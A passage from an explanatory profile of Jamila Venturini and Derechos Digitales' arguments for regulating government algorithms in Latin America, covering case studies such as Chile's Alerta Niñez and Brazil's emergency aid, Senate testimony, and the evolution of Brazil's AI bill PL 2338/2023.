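# Jamila Venturini on AI regulation proposals in Brazil, Chile and Latin America

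## Jamila Venturini and the research on government algorithms

Jamila Venturini is a journalist and researcher who works on technology and human rights in Latin America. They are co-executive director of Derechos Digitales, a non-profit based in Santiago, Chile, and have taken part in the debate over an AI law in Brazil. Many of their arguments concern governments' use of AI, where ministries and courts buy or build software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job offer or a visit from a social worker. Inter-American Dialogue's short biography, *Jamila Venturini*, dates from when they were regional coordinator of Derechos Digitales. It lists a master's degree in social sciences from the Argentine branch of FLACSO, a Latin American graduate school, and membership of LAVITS, a network of researchers who study surveillance.

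Derechos Digitales was founded in 2005. It conducts research, runs campaigns and training, and lobbies governments and companies. In a submission to Brazil's Senate, Derechos Digitales (2022) listed work with UN human rights bodies, with UNESCO on its AI ethics recommendation, and with a World Health Organization committee on AI in health. Venturini did not write all of the organisation's publications, and other researchers carried out most of the case studies below with its support.

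The debate involves two approaches to regulation. Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. Rights-based regulation starts from what affected people are entitled to, such as an explanation, a human review or an appeal. An automated decision system is software that makes or influences a decision about a person, whether or not it uses machine learning, which derives rules from data. A human rights impact assessment, done before a government or company uses a system, examines whose rights the system could harm, how, and whether anyone should use it at all. A moratorium is a temporary ban that lasts until a stated condition, such as proof of safety, is met.

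### Four systems in four countries

Venturini argues from case studies in "AI and Inclusion", a Derechos Digitales project on how Latin American states use automated systems. Canada's International Development Research Centre supported the first studies, and Venturini coordinated them with Juan Carlos Lara and Patricio Velasco. *Decisiones automatizadas en la función pública en América Latina* (Velasco Fuentes and Venturini, 2021) then compared the first four cases.

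| System | Task | Origin | Audits and evaluation, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINE, Brazil | Matches unemployed people with vacancies and training | Microsoft, under an agreement with the economy ministry | No dedicated audit in the work plan |
| Alerta Niñez, Chile | Ranks children by predicted risk | A Chilean and a New Zealand university | Audit reportedly under way, no results public |
| PretorIA, Colombia | Labels and sorts cases for the Constitutional Court | Universities in Bogotá and Buenos Aires, with private funding | None known |
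| Coronavirus UY, Uruguay | Follows COVID-19 symptoms and contacts | Private firms working for free, GeneXus prominent among them | None known, but source code available on request |

All four organised and classified large amounts of data, but none necessarily decided anything on its own at that stage. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini therefore preferred the term "automated decision-making" to "artificial intelligence". They drew on the research group AlgorithmWatch, which had argued that a simple rule-based score can have a major effect on someone's life even if it falls outside most definitions of AI.

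Researchers living in each country did the fieldwork in the second half of 2020, following a common guide. The guide covered the country's population and internet access; its laws and supervisory bodies; the data the system used; how officials decided to adopt it; and the design of the technology, including audits, review and remedies. Because of the pandemic, the researchers worked mostly from official documents, academic papers, press reports and freedom-of-information requests, and did some interviews remotely.

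Velasco Fuentes and Venturini found that most of the systems had begun as an offer from outside the state. The authorities had generally not first defined the problem or established whether they needed the tool to solve it. Chile held a tender but received only one bid. In Uruguay, GeneXus presented the first version of the app two days after the country's first COVID-19 cases, without a public call. Private money paid for the Brazilian and Colombian systems, so legislatures had no public spending to approve and therefore no say. The Brazilian state may have had data to offer instead of money. Official documents raised the possibility of feeding labour-market data into a statistical tool that belongs to Microsoft, although the signed agreement did not specifically mention it. The Brazilian project went ahead even though people in the responsible agency said that the profiling of workers had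 not produced good results in the pilot.

Transparency was poor nearly everywhere. For most of the systems, the researchers got their information only through formal requests, and Chilean officials sometimes answered that they did not have it. Consultation was also limited. In Brazil, 80 workers, employers and employment-service staff took part in a user study, but a council that oversees employment funds and includes union members had no say in the Microsoft agreement. In Chile, the developers interviewed five national experts.

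The rules on reviewing automated decisions differed more. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have these decisions reviewed, but a presidential veto removed the requirement that a human do the review, so another algorithm could do it. Chilean law had no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Uruguayan law let people challenge automated assessments that had legal effects. None of the four systems had a human rights impact assessment beforehand.

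Velasco Fuentes and Venturini found little to object to in PretorIA, the Colombian system. Colombians can file a *tutela*, a petition for the protection of a fundamental right, and the number filed rose from 370,000 in 2009 to 620,000 in 2019. The Constitutional Court has always chosen which of these cases to review at its discretion, without published criteria. PretorIA labels the texts by categories that people have set beforehand. Its designers modelled it on an Argentine system but dropped that system's predictive functions. On the information available, the two researchers saw no effect on individual rights, and thought that publishing the categories could tell citizens more about the court's choices than they had known before. In Uruguay, the app's usefulness was in doubt. About 17% of the population used it by December 2020, while studies put the level needed for a real effect at 40%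 to 60%, or less if health workers also traced contacts by traditional means.

### Chile's Alerta Niñez

Valderrama (2021), in *The Child Alert System*, traced the Chilean system from the tender of September 2018 to its use in twelve municipalities. The Ministry of Social Development wanted to find children at risk of having their rights violated and offer help early. Adolfo Ibáñez University and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology won the contract for 159 million pesos (about 231,000 US dollars).

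The developers started from records of about 3.9 million children aged 15 or under and compiled 280 variables for each child. Of these, 75 came from SENAME, the state child protection service; 32 from the register Chile uses to allocate social benefits; 39 from a programme that follows children from pregnancy onwards; 57 from education records; and 16 from the civil registry. The other 61 described crime and social vulnerability around the child's home.

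No database records "violation of rights" as a variable, so the developers had the model predict contact with SENAME within two years instead. They got the best results with one kind of contact, the separation of a child from the family. They chose LASSO regression, a statistical method that gives each variable a weight and shrinks the weights of uninformative ones to zero. They used two thirds of the records to train the model and one third to test it.

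The models did well by the usual measure, the area under the curve, which was between 0.88 and 0.95. This is the probability that a child who was later separated gets a higher score than one who was not. The developers also found that the 5% of children with the highest scores accounted for 40% to 78% of later separations, depending on the model and age group. These figures don't measure false positives. Five per cent of 3.9 million is roughly 196,000 children, and unless about that many children are separated, most of the children in the top group would never have been separated. Valderrama expected many false positives and noted that the developers had not reported the rate.

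In the municipal offices, the score started a longer process. A coordinator received a ranked list and divided the cases among case managers, who had ten working days to make three attempts to reach each family. Families could refuse. If a family accepted, the case managers visited the home, made their own assessment and agreed a plan of up to four months. Of the children receiving help in November 2020, 56.8% had come through the predictive model, 32% through alerts from the early-childhood programme and 11.2% through local professionals.

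The main weakness is the data. Poorer families use public services more and so leave more records, while problems in richer homes are less likely to come to SENAME's attention. The bias therefore affects both the variables and the outcome the model learned to predict. The developers' own tests showed that the models were better at finding at-risk children in poorer groups, though the developers knew the socioeconomic level of only 28.5% of the children in the all-ages model. Neighbourhood crime figures could make this worse, because more alerts in a poor area lead to more visits, which lead to more alerts.

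Venturini put the point more strongly in May 2022, in testimony to the Commission of Jurists, the experts whom Brazil's Senate had asked to draft an AI bill. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Venturini said that the bias in the database prevented people from the upper classes, by design, from being considered. This claim goes further than the study Venturini cited. Just over half of the variables came from child protection and social programmes, but the school records also covered private schools, and the benefits register included nearly 75% of the population. The data therefore included richer children, although the model was worse at identifying them.

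The developers thought the bias less worrying because a high score led only to an offer of help. Valderrama answered that a family that had not asked for anything might find the call intrusive or stigmatizing, and that it could start conflicts at home. Families also did not know exactly what they were agreeing to, since the consent form covered data "necessary for the targeting of services" but did not mention a risk score. A year and a half after the system began, officials declined interviews and withheld performance figures, saying it was still a pilot.

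The ministry planned to extend the system nationwide in the long term, and a Spanish consultancy was to audit it for bias. Public evidence of what followed is scarce. Five years later, Mantilla and Camacho (2026), in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a submission for Derechos Digitales to the free-expression rapporteur of the Organization of American States, still relied on Valderrama's study and described the system as a pilot when that research was done. The lack of information extends beyond this ministry. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Chile's transparency council reviewed automated and semi-automated systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and public services, and found gaps in the information available about them.

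### Brazil's emergency aid

Alerta Niñez still had a human intermediary between the score and the family, but Brazil's emergency aid of 2020 and 2021 had none. The programme paid cash to people whom the pandemic had left without enough income. The research centre InternetLab studied it with support from Derechos Digitales and published the results in 2022.

The programme was designed to pay people quickly, and it did. The federal savings bank launched a registration app on 7 April 2020, more than 22 million people signed up within 24 hours, and payments began on 9 April. Applicants had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means. Dataprev, a state technology company, then checked each application against several government databases, including the national register of low-income families, and the software granted or refused the money. According to Mantilla and Camacho,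 the programme reached 67.8 million people, roughly a third of the population, making it the largest cash transfer in Brazil's history. They do not give the number of people it turned down.

No official had looked at the software's decisions, and the people it refused had no administrative appeal, so they went to court. Venturini told the Commission of Jurists that this had overloaded the judicial system. Venturini also listed the four forms of exclusion that the InternetLab researchers had identified: missing documents, lack of digital access, limited access to justice, and outdated databases or registration errors. The text message requirement, for instance, took no account of Indigenous and *quilombola* communities (descendants of people who escaped slavery) in areas with poor mobile coverage.

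Human review would have solved only part of the problem. An official who could correct records could have helped someone whom an old database still listed as employed, but not someone who never managed to apply. Any online form would have had that second problem. Checking one database against another does not require machine learning, but the case for regulating even simple software of this kind rests on what was at stake for applicants and on the lack of an appeal.

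### Facial recognition and later cases

For their case studies, Velasco Fuentes and Venturini chose four systems that were central to a public policy and covered different fields (work, child protection, justice, health), so their findings don't show how common a fault is across the region. Three of the four systems were still in a pilot or early phase, and much of what the researchers wrote about rights concerned potential harm. They did not count people whom a system had wronged. But they could establish from tender documents, statutes and official replies whether safeguards such as an open tender, an appeal or an audit existed. Venturini mostly wants a law to require such safeguards, and the case studies are good evidence for that demand.

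In 2021, Venturini and V. Garay wrote a survey of facial recognition in Latin America, published by Al Sur, a group of digital rights organisations from the region. It included remote facial recognition, which identifies people at a distance from images of their faces, often in public places and without their taking part. The survey's title calls facial recognition a "perverse technology". Derechos Digitales cited the survey in 2022 when it told the Brazilian Senate that Brazil, like other countries in the region, was using the technology more and more without proper public debate or specific rules.

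The project has since added cases, some of which examine whether the systems work, a question the first round mostly had to leave open. In the Mexican state of Guanajuato, the education ministry uses software to predict which pupils will drop out. Mantilla and Camacho report that researchers for Derechos Digitales found it had made school staff more aware of the problem but had not reduced dropout. Colombia's prosecutors use an IBM product to link similar criminal complaints. It is not publicly known exactly which data it indexes, and no published evaluation shows how well it performs. In Paraguay, a job-matching portal registered about 64,000 people. Staff still match candidates to vacancies by hand, but the ministry launched the portal without first analysing the risks to workers' privacy.

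Venturini has been more a supervisor than an author in this later work. With Juan Carlos Lara, they oversaw *Inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (García, 2025), a collective study of states' experiences with AI and the risks to human rights. On 1 December 2026, Venturini presented the project's findings at the International Anti-Corruption Conference in Punta Cana, Dominican Republic, on a panel about holding governments to account for the AI they use. The discussion focused on the obstacles outsiders face when they try to audit such systems, especially access to information, and the journalists and activists in the room did exercises on which data an audit requires (Derechos Digitales, 2026).

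## What Venturini wants an AI law to require

Venturini set out most of their demands in their own testimony to the Commission of Jurists on 12 May 2022. Four weeks later they emailed the Commission a longer written submission giving the position of Derechos Digitales. The two texts share whole passages but differ on a few points, such as how much to demand of private companies.

The bills before the Commission consisted largely of principles. In Senado Federal's transcript, Venturini calls such declarations a useful starting point but not a sufficient guarantee against the risks of AI. Venturini cited UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, in which 193 countries, including Brazil, had already agreed that states should ensure human rights impact assessments take place. Derechos Digitales (2022) added that a vague law could do harm. Brazil already had laws on data protection, consumers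 and users of public services, and a new AI law that did not address the disputes about police use of facial recognition might legitimise the technology. The organisation proposed that legislators either explicitly exclude such systems from the law or write specific limits for them.

### A city that scores housing applicants

An invented case shows how the demands would work together. A city has 1,000 subsidised flats to give out each year and 20,000 applicants. A company offers it a free program that scores applicants, adding points for low income, children and years on the waiting list, and deducting them for past rent arrears. The city would offer the flats to the highest scorers.

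This program only adds and subtracts. If the law covered only machine learning, the city could start using the program the next day. Venturini had simple software like this from the case studies in mind when she asked the Commission to revise the bill's definitions. Tarcízio Silva, a Mozilla Foundation fellow who spoke after her, pointed out that AI also includes older "expert systems", which draw on specialists' knowledge of a field.

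If the law covered the program, the city would have to respect the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. Venturini named these without defining them, but they have fairly settled meanings in human rights law. For legality, the city would need a statute that lets its housing office use records of rent arrears. For necessity, it would have to consider whether a less harmful method, such as hiring more clerks, would shorten the queue just as well. For proportionality, it would have to weigh the time saved against the harm to families the program ranks wrongly.

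The next step is a human rights impact assessment, which Venturini wants to cover economic, social, cultural and environmental rights. It should pay particular attention to children, disabled people and older people, and estimate the effect on poverty and inequality. Lawyers and programmers can't do all of that, so the team needs people from other disciplines. In the housing case, the team might find that the deduction for arrears penalises people who have lost their jobs, who may need a flat most. It might also find that street vendors can't document their low income and so miss out on points. The city could then change the formula or drop the program, and Venturini said explicitly that the assessment should guide this decision.

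According to Mendes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice*, Paola Ricaurte of the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey suggested first asking whether technology is the best way to deal with the problem before starting any such project. If it is, the second question is whether the technology has to be proprietary. The city in the example began with a company's offer, so it would have to go back and ask both questions.

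The city would also have to consult the people affected during the assessment. Venturini asked for several formats, "not only" the internet, and Derechos Digitales specified in-person meetings. A web form would miss applicants without internet access, who are probably among the poorest. At a meeting in an informal settlement, officials might learn that several families share one postal address and that the program counts them as a single household, which the developers could hardly have found in the data.

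If the city goes ahead, it has to evaluate the program regularly and publish the reports. Venturini said these should contain the risks or abuses found, the measures to reduce or repair them, and the reasons for continuing or stopping. Suppose that people from informal settlements make up 20% of eligible applicants but receive only 5% of the 1,000 flats in the first year. The city would have to look into the gap and defend its decision in public, even though it could reflect differences in need rather than discrimination. Derechos Digitales didn't want trade secrets to block audits or keep people from understanding a system, so the company couldn't use them to refuse an audit.

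The organisation also asked for explanations that citizens can understand, human oversight in specific cases, possible rules on civil liability, and collective lawsuits like those that Brazil's data protection law allows. A right of appeal is missing from its summary of what the law should contain and from Venturini's recommendations in May, although both texts criticise Brazil's emergency aid program for lacking one. A family whose record the program has merged with its neighbours' needs an official who can correct it within days, because an annual report or a collective lawsuit will come too late to help.

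### Moratoria and the burden of proof

The company also offers cameras that recognise tenants' faces as they approach their building and keep everyone else out. For these, Venturini starts from a moratorium. In their statement, they cited Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had called for one on facial recognition in 2021. Danilo Doneda, the Commission member who moderated the panel, then asked whether the law should forbid some uses of AI. Venturini answered that an international consensus was forming on limiting remote facial recognition, at least until there was enough proof that it was safe and created neither new discrimination nor barriers to fundamental rights. Venturini said the companies that develop the systems have to supply this proof.

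The burden of proof matters because the two sides have very unequal access to the evidence. A tenant locked out by a camera knows about one failure, while the company has the code and the test results, or could produce them.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 1,000 tenants come home twice a day and the cameras fail to recognise them 1% of the time, causing 20 lockouts a day. If the error rate is 3% for 200 dark-skinned tenants and 0.5% for the other 800, the first group suffers 12 of the 20 lockouts despite being a fifth of the tenants, and the company could still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. Venturini had this kind of use in mind when they told the Commission that facial recognition in Latin America was already controlling access to public spaces, and that its failures with non-white people could therefore shut them out of those spaces.

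Silva supported the demand with the idea of a "reactive moratorium". In Silva's view, the harms of facial recognition, and of mistaken identification in criminal cases before it, were already on record, whereas critics often treat a moratorium as a precaution against possible risks. Estela Aranha, another member of the Commission, asked whether the speakers knew of any other public policy that a state adopts knowing it discriminates.

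Venturini left open who would judge the companies' proof and how much would be enough. Without an independent body and a published standard, a company's own tests could end the moratorium, or a reluctant authority could prolong it indefinitely. Derechos Digitales also cited Bachelet's concern that remote recognition takes away people's ability to live unobserved. More accurate cameras would lock out fewer tenants, but they would make this problem worse. If this is the main objection, a permanent ban makes more sense than a moratorium. In its submission, the organisation mentions prohibiting some types of AI and refers to a campaign by more than 40 organisations for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. Venturini's phrase "at least until" is compatible with both a moratorium and a permanent ban.

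Venturini proposed stricter rules for private companies in their May testimony than Derechos Digitales did in its June submission. They said that any AI system should come with concrete guarantees, before it goes on the market, that it is safe, tested and stable and that someone has analysed its impact. Systems without these guarantees should face a moratorium too. The submission proposed making impact assessments compulsory at least for projects with state support, including subsidies and purchases, and said legislators could use incentives for the rest. A private landlord who bought the same scoring program would have to wait for an impact analysis under Venturini's proposal, but might only be encouraged to do one under the submission's.

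### Combining risks and rights

Clara Iglesias Keller, also a member of the Commission, asked the panel how a law could combine risk-based and rights-based regulation. Keller's example was software that estimates how employable someone is. Nobody was discussing banning it, but it could gravely harm particular groups. The housing score is a similar case. Venturini tried to reply, but the sound failed and the chair invited written answers. The June submission doesn't directly address Keller's question.

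Venturini's demands seem to give rights more weight than risk, because they include an impact assessment for every use of AI in the public sector. The level of risk determines whether a moratorium applies, while rights determine what the assessment team counts as harm and what applicants can demand of the city, such as an explanation. Under a purely risk-based law, legislators could place housing scores in a low tier and release the city from most of its duties before anyone had studied the effects. Venturini's approach prevents this, but it requires assessing many systems that turn out to be harmless.

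### Delay, ordinary software and token consultation

The most practical objection is that assessments delay useful services. Derechos Digitales accepted that concern for the economy was legitimate, especially during a severe crisis in a country that mostly exports raw materials. But it cited Article 170 of Brazil's constitution, under which the economic order exists to secure a dignified life for everyone, and argued that true innovation improves people's living conditions. Venturini told the Commission more bluntly that there is no room for free experimentation with technologies that pose concrete risks to fundamental rights.

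This is a fair answer for the housing score, since the city can keep using its current way of allocating flats for another six months. It works less well for emergency aid. People without income in April 2020 needed money that month, and waiting for public meetings would have harmed the people the assessment is meant to protect. Neither Venturini nor Derechos Digitales proposed an exception for emergencies, but one could fit into their scheme because the organisation wanted assessment to continue throughout a system's life. A government could start paying at once, provide an appeal from the first day and complete the full study by a fixed date.

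Delay also does harm when the existing procedure is unfair. A member of the public asked the panel, through the Senate's website, whether AI could help counteract human bias. Doneda mentioned the question, but the panel had no time to answer it. If housing officials have favoured their acquaintances for years, even a crude points formula might be an improvement. An assessment therefore has to compare the program with what the officials do now, but neither text explicitly includes this comparison. Venturini comes closest when she complains that governments buy systems without considering less harmful options.

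A wide definition creates a different problem, because governments use a lot of software. Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo who spoke on the next panel, said AI is a field of knowledge and very difficult to regulate as a whole. A translation tool or a football video game poses much less risk than a system used in migration procedures. Cortiz wanted regulation to start from each system's purpose and the risks of that task, just as people may put solar panels on their roofs but may not enrich uranium.

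Venturini did not reply to this objection, but the two views are compatible if the law's coverage depends on what the software does. A law on automated decision systems would cover a spreadsheet that ranks housing applicants but not the spellchecker on the same computer. It would still require too much in some cases. The city may have used a simple points table for decades, and a full study with public meetings would be a lot of work for a formula that anyone can check by hand. A short first review could identify which systems need the full study, although that would bring back some of the risk tiers.

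Finally, consultation can be a formality. Mendes describes how Chile's government worked with several public agencies and consulted interested parties when it applied UNESCO's recommendation, but left out civil society. Venturini's requirements would make that omission harder because governments would have to include representatives of the groups that a system may affect, especially those excluded from earlier policy debates. Derechos Digitales also wanted the impact reports to show the public's participation. But a government can hold well-attended meetings and then do what it had already planned, and neither text addresses that case. Requiring it to answer the main criticisms in writing would at least give a court something to examine.

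### Who should take part

Venturini and Derechos Digitales gave two main reasons for public participation. It brings in groups that governments have usually ignored, and the organisation argued that the design and use of AI systems are unlikely to become transparent without it. Silva added a third reason when discussing consent, which is that someone who is going hungry can't freely refuse a face scan required to receive a food parcel. Individual consent is therefore weak protection in the services that poor people depend on, so the public needs a say before the government sets the conditions.

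The dropout-prediction software in Guanajuato, Mexico, illustrates the weakness. The education ministry obtains tacit or express consent through a simplified privacy notice. Derechos Digitales (2026) found that the notice has no provisions on this system and no explicit safeguards against discriminatory or secondary uses of the data. Parents can agree to it without learning that software will estimate whether their child is going to leave school.

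Venturini applied the same argument to lawmaking. They asked the Senate to give the Commission more time and to involve more people, and Derechos Digitales requested a public consultation on the finished draft. On 21 May 2024 Venturini delivered comments by Derechos Digitales (2024) to the UN advisory body on AI, at its consultation for Latin America and the Caribbean. That August the organisation and several research networks brought academics and activists to Rio de Janeiro for the three-day meeting that Mendes summarised.

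In the foreword to Mendes's report, Venturini, Ricaurte and Fernanda Bruno wrote that debates on AI rules were moving fast, on agendas and timetables "not always known", and mostly without adequate input from civil society and Latin American countries. They also counted more people as having a stake in AI, because it depends on workers who sort and label data, often in very precarious conditions, and on minerals that companies extract from nature reserves or land sacred to Indigenous peoples. A city can't consult all of these people before it buys a housing program. To protect them, the law needs other instruments, such as labour and mining rules or conditions in public contracts.

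Venturini's colleagues have continued this work at the UN and in the region. In March 2026, Lara Castro (2026), in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, urged the UN to base its new forum on international human rights law and pointed to its mandate to involve more than governments. In early December 2026, Derechos Digitales said it had followed the negotiations on eLAC2028, a digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, and argued for human rights safeguards on states' use of AI. Rodríguez (2026), in *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital*, reports that 24 countries approved the agenda in São Paulo and want the region to produce technology as well as consume it.

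More local production wouldn't necessarily mean better protection. At the Rio meeting, Pedro Vaca, the free-expression rapporteur of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, warned that AI developers in the region tend to copy the dominant models of the Global North. A government that promotes its own AI industry may also be less eager to restrict it.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

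In their testimony, Venturini concentrated on discrimination, surveillance and the loss of access to benefits and public places. In the 2024 foreword, they also raised harm to workers and the environment. Venturini didn't discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI in either text.

Nicole Solano Chavarría argues in a column for Derechos Digitales, *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito* (2026), that AI companies have moved from promising utopia to warning of the apocalypse, and that both stories present the technology as inevitable and as having a will of its own. According to Solano Chavarría, this helps the companies raise investors' expectations, avoid responsibility and influence regulation. Solano Chavarría thinks people should ask who is developing AI and in whose interest, rather than whether it will end the world, and should demand democratic rules for the harm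 it already does. The 2024 report also rejected both apocalyptic views and the belief that technology solves every social problem.

The argument about motives is a good reason to be suspicious when companies help write the rules, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. The column links to an *El País* story about an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI could kill us before 2030, and someone who gives up a job at an AI company has less to gain from investors' enthusiasm. Human control over the development of AI doesn't rule out a catastrophe either, since people also decided to build nuclear weapons.

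There is a practical case for regulating severe risks as well. Much of Venturini's procedure relies on finding and correcting mistakes. For example, the city sees that its formula is unfair, changes it and offers the next flat to the family it overlooked. Nobody could correct an engineered epidemic this way. The city's assessment team also couldn't detect such a danger. If the housing office added a chatbot based on an advanced model, the team could check whether it gave applicants wrong advice, but not whether the underlying model could help someone attack the electricity grid. Specialists with extensive access to the model need to test for that before its release.

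If developers have to show that a facial recognition system is safe before anyone uses it, as Venturini argues, it is hard to see why the makers of far more powerful models should have to show less. Legislators in Brazil or Chile still have reasons to begin with the harms that Venturini describes, because those harms are happening now and a national government has far more control over its own ministries than over a developer in California. But the two sets of rules would mostly apply to different organisations, so the housing office would still have to do its own assessment even if a few developers had to test their models.

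## Brazil: from the first drafts to bill PL 2338/2023

Three AI bills were pending in Brazil's Congress when Venturini testified in May 2022. PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, had only a few articles. Most stated principles, but one limited AI to assisting human decisions and made whoever supervised a system liable for the damage it caused. PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, was a similar set of ethical principles and guidelines.

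PL 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had advanced furthest. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a revised version in September 2021 by 413 votes to 15. Under this version, the state would intervene only where necessary, and each sector's regulators would write most of the rules. Liability would normally depend on fault, so an injured person would usually have to prove that the company was negligent.

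### Principles without duties

Derechos Digitales objected that the bills lacked concrete duties. One bill mentioned risk management, but only as a general concept. A ministry could have endorsed every principle in the bills without having to consult anyone, publish anything or stop using a harmful system. Derechos Digitales also called the bills' language unbalanced and even excessive in favour of economic interests.

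The definitions in PL 21/2020 were also a problem because they expressly excluded automation that only follows preset rules and cannot learn. This would probably have left out Brazil's emergency aid software, one of the two examples Venturini gave the Commission.

None of the bills set specific limits on facial recognition. Derechos Digitales contrasted this with Brazil's position abroad. In October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council had adopted a resolution on digital privacy proposed by Brazil and Germany. The resolution listed tracking, facial recognition, predicting behaviour and scoring individuals among the uses of AI that most endanger human rights. Courts in Latin America had also found that some uses of facial recognition in public places unjustifiably threatened fundamental rights. Derechos Digitales feared that a generic AI law would override this progress in the courts and in public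 debate.

Its two options were a general law that expressly excluded such systems and specific limits for each use. The exclusion would leave police facial recognition under existing law, and nobody could cite the AI law as permission for it. The general law would be quicker to write, but the police could go on using their cameras in the meantime. Specific limits could protect people sooner, if the drafters understood policing well enough to write them.

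For this reason Derechos Digitales linked specific rules on policing to a larger Commission, more time and new consultations. It asked for the same care with essential public services, with representatives of the affected groups taking part. One of its examples was Projeto Horus, an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy and school dropout that was already spreading to other countries, including Brazil.

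According to Senado Federal, the Commission scheduled thirteen speakers for its hearings on 12 May 2022, on three panels about bias, trustworthy design and the rights of affected people. Each speaker on Venturini's panel had up to fifteen minutes. The Commission got more time and delivered its draft in December 2022, with a report of more than 900 pages.

### The 2023 text

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. It combined risk-based and rights-based regulation. Everyone affected by an AI system would have some rights, while the duties of developers and users would increase with the risk.

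If a welfare agency wants to buy software that decides who gets a benefit, the supplier first has to assess the system and determine its risk level. If the risk is "excessive", the bill bans the system. In the 2023 text, this category covered subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves or others, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and general "social scores" that the state uses unfairly to ration services.

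The bill doesn't ban the benefit software but lists it among high-risk uses, which also include hiring, education, medical diagnosis, the courts and border control. The supplier and the agency therefore have to keep records, test the system's reliability and take measures against discrimination. They also need an algorithmic impact assessment, which resembles the human rights impact assessment Venturini had asked for. Qualified and independent assessors identify the risks and how to reduce them, update the assessment while the system is in use, and publish their conclusions, except for trade secrets.

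The 2023 text placed further duties on public bodies. They would have to hold a public consultation and a hearing before using the system, and record who used it and for what purpose. If they could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the assessment, they would have to stop using it.

If the software turned down an applicant, they could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Applicants for emergency aid had lacked this last option. The 2023 text also made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage even if they had not been negligent. The government would choose the regulator, which could suspend a system or impose a fine of up to 50 million reais per violation.

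For companies, the fine also could not exceed 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. The 50-million-real ceiling would be 0.5% of revenue for a group with revenue of 10 billion reais, so the maximum fine would be a smaller share of revenue for the largest companies than for medium-sized ones.

### The Pontes alternative and the Senate vote

Senator Marcos Pontes proposed an alternative text in December 2023. Pontes, who was science minister when the ministry published Brazil's AI strategy in 2021, thought the jurists' bill focused too much on restrictions and could hold back Brazilian technology. His text also classified systems by risk, but it imposed fewer duties and gave more room to research and development. It did not replace the jurists' bill, although later versions of that bill moved somewhat closer to it.

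Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur of a temporary Senate committee on AI, rewrote PL 2338 several times during 2024. According to the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the committee received 47 amendments on 2 December 2024 and approved a new text three days later. The full Senate passed it on 10 December, with four senators recorded as voting against. Outsiders had only days to study the last changes to a bill that had been in the Senate for a year and a half.

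The Senate also archived seven other bills, including the three from 2019 to 2021. One of these was PL 21/2020, which the deputies had passed by a large majority. When PL 2338 reached the Chamber in March 2025, the deputies therefore had to consider a much stricter bill than the one they had passed.

### What changed in the approved text

The approved text keeps the basic structure of bans, a high-risk list, impact assessments and rights. It adds bans on autonomous weapons and on systems that use a person's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime. The second ban covers much of what critics call predictive policing. Derechos Digitales noted in 2022 that some countries were considering such a ban.

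Other changes weakened the bill. The initial risk assessment became optional for most developers, except those of generative and general-purpose AI. Many of the other duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a company that wrongly considers its software harmless can skip the impact assessment unless a regulator notices. The committee also took social media's content selection and recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

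Everyone still has the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review now apply only to high-risk systems. The stricter liability rule is also gone. Who pays for damage will depend on the consumer and civil codes, although judges can shift the burden of proof to the company when the victim is in a much weaker position.

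The table compares the approved text with six of the demands that Venturini or Derechos Digitales made in 2022.

| Demand | Text approved in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| A definition that includes simple software | Covers systems that "infer" results from data; fixed formulas probably fall outside |
| A human rights impact assessment before every public use | An algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems only, public or private |
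| Consultation of affected people, in person as well as online | No duty on public bodies as firm as the consultation and hearing in the 2023 text |
| Regular evaluation and published reports | Assessments updated during use; conclusions public except for trade secrets |
| A moratorium on remote facial recognition until companies prove it safe | A ban on live use in public places, with four exceptions and no requirement of proof |
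| Guarantees of safety before any system goes on the market | Tests and documentation for high-risk systems; first risk assessment mostly optional |

The gap in the first row could leave people without the protections in several other rows. If a court decides that the fixed eligibility rules in the emergency aid software aren't inference, the AI law would not cover the most important Brazilian case behind Venturini's demands or the points formula for housing applicants. Applicants would have only the weaker right to a review under the data protection law.

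The high-risk list also leaves uncertainty. It includes software that assesses eligibility for public assistance, which clearly covers a program that grants or refuses a benefit. But a Brazilian ministry with a ranking system like Chile's Alerta Niñez could argue that the software did not assess eligibility and only informed a decision made by staff. The regulator can add uses to the list, but a family would have to wait until it did.

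Some of the demands were more successful. People can defend their rights under the bill in collective lawsuits, as Derechos Digitales had requested. The approved text also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and requires public bodies that use them to provide explanations and human review. This last requirement may be the most useful part of the bill for a family that loses a benefit because of an outdated record, if the bill covers the software involved.

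### Police use of facial recognition

The 2023 text allowed the police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. The use also had to involve a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. No such federal law existed, so the article would have worked as a moratorium. Congress could have ended it by passing a statute, without any company having to prove that its system was safe.

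The approved text dropped the need for a separate law. It bans live remote biometric identification in places open to the public, except for these purposes:

- To gather evidence in a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior authorisation. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in the crime and no other available way to get the evidence, and minor offences don't count.
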